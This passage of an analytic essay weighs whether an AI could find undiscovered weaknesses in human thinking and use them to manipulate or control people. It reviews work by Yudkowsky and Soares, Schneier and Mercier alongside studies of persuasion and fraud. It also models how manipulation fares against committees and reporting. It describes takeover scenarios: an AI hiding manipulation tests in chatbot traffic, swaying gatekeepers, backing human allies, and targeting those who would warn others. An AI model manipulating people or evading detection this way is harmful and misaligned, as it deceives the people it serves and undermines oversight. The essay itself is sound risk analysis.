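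For the same reason, nobody can say how strong an undiscovered weakness would be. Researchers often can't predict the size of a known effect until they run the experiment, so they have even less basis for estimating an unknown one. Past results give some reason to expect modest effects, since most of those in *Many Labs 2* shrank and the average effect of nudges nearly vanished after correction for publication bias. But people chose those influences, and a machine search could test far more possibilities and keep the most powerful, as the search with robust image networks did.

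Researchers could start to estimate the strength of such weaknesses by having an AI search for new ways to influence harmless choices, then testing a random sample of its suggestions on new participants. They would have to record the AI's predictions before each test and publish the failures as well as the successes. Otherwise the first reported weaknesses would probably look stronger than they are, as many earlier findings in psychology did.

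## The argument that AI could find undiscovered weaknesses

Some people who worry about advanced AI suspect that it could find undiscovered weaknesses in the human mind and use them to control what people do. The best-known statement of this idea is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). The book argues that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would defeat humanity in a conflict.

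Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the less people understand a domain, the more a smarter opponent can do in it that would astonish them. Aztec warriors watching a Spanish ship could not have guessed that it carried sticks that kill people when pointed at them. Scientists understand vision better than most of what the brain does, and they have used that knowledge to build new optical illusions. Nobody knows how the brain encodes a memory or puts together the meaning of a sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask whether a superintelligence could create "memory illusions", which would reliably make someone remember an order her boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions", which would reliably cause a mistake in reasoning.

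They answer, "Maybe, maybe not. We don't know." They then tell a story of an AI takeover in which the machine has no such power, because their wider argument doesn't require it. They are mainly making a claim about human ignorance, which is more cautious than the idea people often take from the passage.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Accountants hack the tax code, and he thinks people can be hacked too. The brain evolved for life in small family groups in East Africa, and it relies on shortcuts that others can exploit. He expects AI to exploit these shortcuts with greater speed, scale and scope. But his examples are familiar ones, such as advertising, disinformation and the fear that terrorists create, and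 he does not predict a hidden trick that controls people outright.

In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein (2026) compare the brain with software more directly. They point out that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, although the company had not specifically trained it to. They think we should assume that the ability to influence people will also emerge as models improve.

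None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. Human thinking has errors that others can exploit.
2. People found the known errors by a slow and narrow search, so more exist.
3. A capable AI could find some of the others.
4. Some of those would be strong and reliable enough to control actions with serious consequences.
5. People could not notice or block them in time.

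### Known errors and unknown ones

Few people would dispute that human thinking has exploitable errors, as the examples of the missing ace, the invented barn and the pension plan that people join by default show. Ginis and Klein raise the difficulty that software has an intended function and the human mind does not, which can make it hard to say where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. That matters to anyone writing a law, but the errors exist wherever the line is drawn.

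The evidence that more errors exist is also fairly good, at least for vision. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists several recent ones. In 2022 Bruno Laeng and colleagues published a still picture of a black hole that seems to expand, and found that viewers' pupils widened as if they were about to enter a dark place. In another example, a model of how the visual system signals colour predicted that people could experience colours that no real surface could have. They can, by staring at one colour until the eye tires and then looking at another. This is close to the kind of evidence that would support the argument, because a theory predicted the effect rather than someone finding it by chance.

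By the companion paper's own account, some of its examples are less relevant, and all of them concern how things look. If people keep finding new errors, that is a reason to expect more of them, but not to expect much stronger ones. The remaining errors may even tend to be weaker, because people are more likely to have come across the strong ones already.

The reply is that a new technology can expose weaknesses that people could not have found before. Hardly anyone could have had a seizure from a red and blue cartoon before colour television. Well-understood machines can also have serious faults that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how security researchers recovered a secret key from a phone by filming a power light on a device connected to it. Engineers had designed every part of that system without foreseeing the leak, and nobody designed the brain or fully understands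 it. But the attack worked only because the phone kept using the key for about an hour. An undiscovered weakness in people might also depend on conditions that an attacker could seldom arrange.

### Whether an AI could find them

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good precedent for machines solving problems that looked hopeless. In 2006 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a superintelligence worked out how certain proteins fold, and critics called it fantasy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are nowhere near superintelligent, have since learned to predict the shapes of almost all natural proteins.

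AlphaFold, however, learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and researchers could check its predictions against new measurements. No comparable archive exists of what people heard and what it made them believe and do. The choices used to train Centaur and the conversations stored by chatbot companies come closest, but neither covers situations that people have not yet faced.

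Schneier describes the problem in more general terms in *When AIs Start Hacking*, also from 2021. He writes that before an AI can find a new hack, someone has to put the rules of the system in a form a computer can use. The AI also needs a goal and feedback on how well it is doing. Chess provides all of this, but most human affairs are too ambiguous, and he regards that ambiguity as a defence in the near term. Language models have since weakened the defence, because they can work in ordinary language without anyone writing out the rules. They still need feedback, which is harder to get from people than from software. A model looking for a fault in a program can run it thousands of times in private and see immediately whether it crashes. A person remembers the last attempt, may hide her reaction, and can complain.

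The amount of feedback an AI would need depends on how strong the weakness is. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. Suppose 10 per cent of people normally agree to a request. If a new approach raises that to 12 per cent, the test needs about 3,900 people in each group. If it raises the rate to 40 per cent, the test needs only about 33. An AI would risk exposure if it tested thousands of slight effects on unsuspecting people, but it could confirm a powerful effect with little risk if it already had a good idea of where to look. Salesmen, preachers and psychologists have also been able to run small tests, though, so someone would probably have found a powerful weakness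 by now if it were easy to trigger. Any that remain are likely to depend on something unusual.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need few experiments because it would run simulations and learn far more from each observation than people do, as Einstein did when he drew large conclusions from a few facts about light. But Einstein worked in a science that already had exact laws. Psychology has no such laws for beliefs, so a simulated person would have the same gaps as the data used to build it.

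An AI that ran a popular chatbot would be better able to find weaknesses, since it could hide its tests among millions of conversations a day. It could plausibly find modest weaknesses that show up immediately in ordinary conversation.

### Evolved vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. Communication can evolve only if listeners benefit from it on average. If liars could easily have exploited listeners, those who ignored what they heard would have done better, and people would eventually have stopped listening. Mercier concludes that we evolved ways of checking what others tell us. We compare a claim with what we already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and whether she has a reason to mislead us. He calls this open vigilance, because it lets people accept good information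 as well as reject bad.

He also argues that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a conspiracy theory spread that a pizza restaurant in Washington was holding children captive. Polls suggested that millions of Americans took it seriously, but only one man went there with a rifle to free the children. Most of the others did nothing, which would be strange if they truly believed that children were being held there.

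A commenter on the forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* tentatively suggests that AI may take longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics. The commenter reasons that persuading others has long helped people to survive and have children, whereas solving equations has not, so evolution has probably made people much better at persuasion. The prediction already looks wrong for text conversations, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes the trials in which AI persuaded people more effectively than experts did.

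Vigilance also evolved to deal with other people. It relies on clues such as a speaker's reputation, her interests, and whether she has lied before, which may be missing or misleading when the speaker is a machine. Schneier cites a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, even though they had just seen it navigate badly. With an alarm sounding and little time to think, they may have felt that a poor guide was better than none, but the result is still hard to reconcile with careful checking of a source's competence. Vigilance may also offer little protection against a false memory, because the memory seems to come from the person herself.

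Mercier's argument gives us reason to doubt that people are easy to control. But it can't rule out a weakness that no human deceiver was ever able to exploit, because people would have had no pressure to develop a defence against it.

### What advertisers and propagandists found

For centuries, advertisers, swindlers and governments have looked for ways to influence people, with a great deal of money at stake. If a strong and general weakness existed, we might expect them to have found it.

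Attempts at mass persuasion have mostly had modest results. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) studied television advertising for 288 American consumer brands and estimated that doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1 per cent. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect of advertising and canvassing on how people vote in general elections is zero. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that antisemitic Nazi radio broadcasts increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and seem to have backfired in places without one.

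Defenders of the argument reply that these persuaders had almost nothing to guide their search. A television advertisement is the same for everybody, and the company learns weeks later, from total sales, whether it might have worked. Ginis and Klein compare even modern scams and online testing to guessing a password by trying one combination after another. They expect AI systems to predict whom a message will work on, when, and why.

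However, social media companies have had individual records and quick feedback for well over a decade, so we can see some of what a better search produces. During the American elections of 2010, Facebook showed tens of millions of users a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) found that the reminder raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points compared with no message. It was a single message that nobody had optimised by trial and error. The companies have put far more effort into keeping people on their sites and have been much more successful at it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) estimated that self-control problems account for about 31 per cent of the time people spend on social media.

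This is evidence for the argument, because a machine search with plenty of feedback found ways to make people spend hours a week on something many of them would rather do less. But watching another video is easy and pleasant, and has no immediate downside. The companies would presumably also like an equally effective way to make people buy a car, and they do not appear to have found one.

Fraud is different because some victims do make enormous sacrifices. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to it in 2024, and victims of long investment or romance frauds may hand over everything they own. This shows that deception can control actions with serious consequences, but only in a small minority of the people fraudsters approach. Fraudsters usually tell a false story that would justify the payment if it were true.

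### A sentence that compels its reader

We can test the premise about control by imagining its most extreme form, a picture or sentence that makes anyone who sees it do a particular thing. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in another forum essay, *Levels of superpersuasion*, doubts such a sentence could exist. He says no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way."

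Caplan is probably right about his example, but ten words can have a dramatic effect. "The building is on fire. Leave by the back stairs" will get nearly everyone out of a room if they believe it. In January 2018 a state agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across Hawaii, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Many people ran for shelter, and others tried to find out whether the warning was true. The message was powerful because its readers trusted the sender and wanted to live, so it gave them a false reason to take shelter, as they would have chosen to do if a missile had really been coming. It would have been much less effective if it had told them to do something obviously harmful to themselves.

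A compelling sentence would have to work without such a reason. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the best argument that such a sentence is possible. If a person is physically able to do something, there must be some state of her brain that would lead her to do it, so an AI would only have to work out that state and bring it about. Scientists have already triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen brain cells.

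They did so by inserting light-sensitive proteins into the cells and shining light directly on the brain. A sentence has to reach the brain through the eyes or ears, and may be unable to produce the required state. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ sequences of ten words, which is far too many to try one at a time, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them would work. A combination lock is sure to have a combination that opens it because a locksmith set one, whereas nobody designed the brain to respond to a particular sentence.

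Another reason for doubt in the essay is that two people who talk and behave alike may differ in ways that an AI could not detect from their words. Similarly, two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. More intelligence doesn't necessarily overcome such limits. A brilliant chess program allowed only half its pieces can lose to a mediocre player. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this objection to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

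The sentence is more plausible if its supposed effect is smaller. To make every reader send her savings to a stranger, it would have to keep her intent on doing so through every step of the payment, whatever else she knows or wants. No documented effect is nearly that strong. Flashing images can trigger a seizure but can't make someone perform a specific action, and the program that steered 70 per cent of choices in the two-button task did so when the choices hardly mattered to anyone.

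If the sentence has to work on only one reader, an AI could write it using what it knows about her. If a conversation is allowed, the AI can also respond to her doubts. If it can give her a reason to act, it can falsely tell her that her son is in custody and needs bail. Criminals have used this story for years, and some people do pay. But the story doesn't compel her to pay, and using it doesn't require discovering a new weakness.

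The premise that some undiscovered weaknesses would be strong and reliable enough to control serious actions is therefore the weakest of the five. The other premises have at least partial precedents, such as the new visual illusions and the machine searches that found pictures and reward schedules that sway people. Of the known cases that bear on this premise, some are strong but cannot be directed, some can be directed but are weak, and others work only by giving people a reason that would be a good one if it were true. The premise could still be true. *Levels of superpersuasion* allows that an AI might match the most charismatic leaders in history and tailor its appeal to each person, but says anything beyond that would be surprising.

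### Gatekeepers and large numbers

Even an influence that falls far short of control can matter if an AI applies it to the right people or to enough of them. Many institutions require several people to agree on a decision, to limit what one mistaken or corrupt person can do. Suppose five people, deciding independently, must all approve a dangerous request, and each would normally approve it half the time. If an AI raises each person's chance of approving to 70 per cent, the chance that all five approve rises from about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) to about 17 per cent (0.7⁵).

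| People who must all agree | Each agrees 50% of the time | Each agrees 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% |
| 3 | 13% | 34% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% |

The attempt still fails about five times in six, so the committee does offer protection. But the same influence that made one person 1.4 times as likely to agree made the whole committee more than five times as likely to agree. Anyone who judged the risk from tests on individuals would underestimate it.

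The odds look worse for the defenders if an AI needs to influence only one person and it doesn't matter who. If an influence works on 1 per cent of people and an AI tries it on 1,000 of them, the chance that it fails on everyone is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Fraudsters already work this way, sending huge numbers of messages that nearly everyone ignores.

Requiring a second person greatly reduces the AI's chance of success. If the 1,000 people work in 500 fixed pairs and the AI has to succeed with both members of a pair, its chance with any one pair is 1 in 10,000, and its chance with at least one of the 500 is about 5 per cent.

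Reporting also lowers the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, one in ten of those who resist reports it, and the first report stops the attempt. Each approach then has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 9.9 per cent chance of being reported. The chance that the AI succeeds before anyone reports it is 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. An AI could avoid this by approaching all 1,000 people at once, though someone might then notice the surge in messages.

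This assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. A single forged document might fool the whole committee. If the chance of that is one in ten, and each member otherwise approves half the time, the overall chance of approval is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 13 per cent. That is nearly as bad as raising every member's chance of approving to 70 per cent. Five people are not really five separate checks if they all ask the same chatbot for advice, or if they share the same illusion, as they would when judging the squares in the checker shadow. Colleagues can also protect one another, as when seeing two others refuse led most of Milgram's participants to stop.

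The independence assumption matters most for the weaknesses this argument concerns, which are strong and shared by nearly everyone. Committees and pairs would fail against such a weakness, because whatever worked on one member would probably work on the next. They are very effective against a weakness that affects only a few people.

### Noticing and adapting

Victims of manipulation may not notice it. Ginis and Klein observe that people who lose money can see that it is gone, whereas people whose beliefs have shifted usually find a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all. The participants who defended photographs they had not chosen are a small example. Cognitive weaknesses are also harder to fix than faults in software. Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in the long run because people can repair software, tax law and financial systems once they have found the faults,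 but there is no comparable way to correct a weakness shared by a billion people.

But people can change their habits and rules. After the *Pokémon* broadcast, viewers were as susceptible to flashing as before, but broadcasters stopped showing it to them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an opponent whose case centres on this ability to adapt. A computer can be working normally one minute and be under an attacker's control the next, whereas societies notice odd events even when they can't explain them, and they resist. If employees at several banks began sending money to strangers for no reason, the banks would halt payments long before any psychologist understood the cause.

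This defense would work well against an influence that an AI had to use repeatedly and visibly, but badly against one that needed to succeed only once or that changed opinions too slowly for anyone to notice. An attacker might also start by manipulating the people whose job is to warn others.

### When ordinary deception is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares answer most of these objections by saying that their case doesn't depend on undiscovered weaknesses. They think a much weaker attack by a superintelligence would be enough to defeat humanity. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take power through human allies. Lenin and Hitler gained control of countries by means that other people understood, so an AI could back many ambitious people at once, concentrate on those who made progress, and keep trying through years of failure.

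*Levels of superpersuasion* is more sceptical about great persuaders. Rasputin had influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, and other people ended it by murdering him. Such persuaders may owe more to their circumstances than to a skill that a machine could copy. The essay also notes that the psychologist B. F. Skinner expected behavioural science to give governments as much control over whole populations as Hitler had. The science turned out to be too hard, which is a warning to anyone who expects the same of AI.

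But an AI could do serious harm without being another Lenin. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting in which everyone else was a deepfake. As far as anyone knows, he was reasoning normally from false evidence. An AI with money could also pay people, which requires no deception if they don't ask what the work is for.

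This reply is a good reason to worry about AI, but it is not evidence that undiscovered weaknesses exist. If ordinary lies are enough, an AI has less need to look for anything stranger. Ordinary lies are also a more familiar problem. A company can require staff to confirm any large payment by calling a colleague on a number they already have, which would probably have prevented Arup's loss. The same rule would give some protection against a sentence that compelled its reader, as long as the colleague had not read it.
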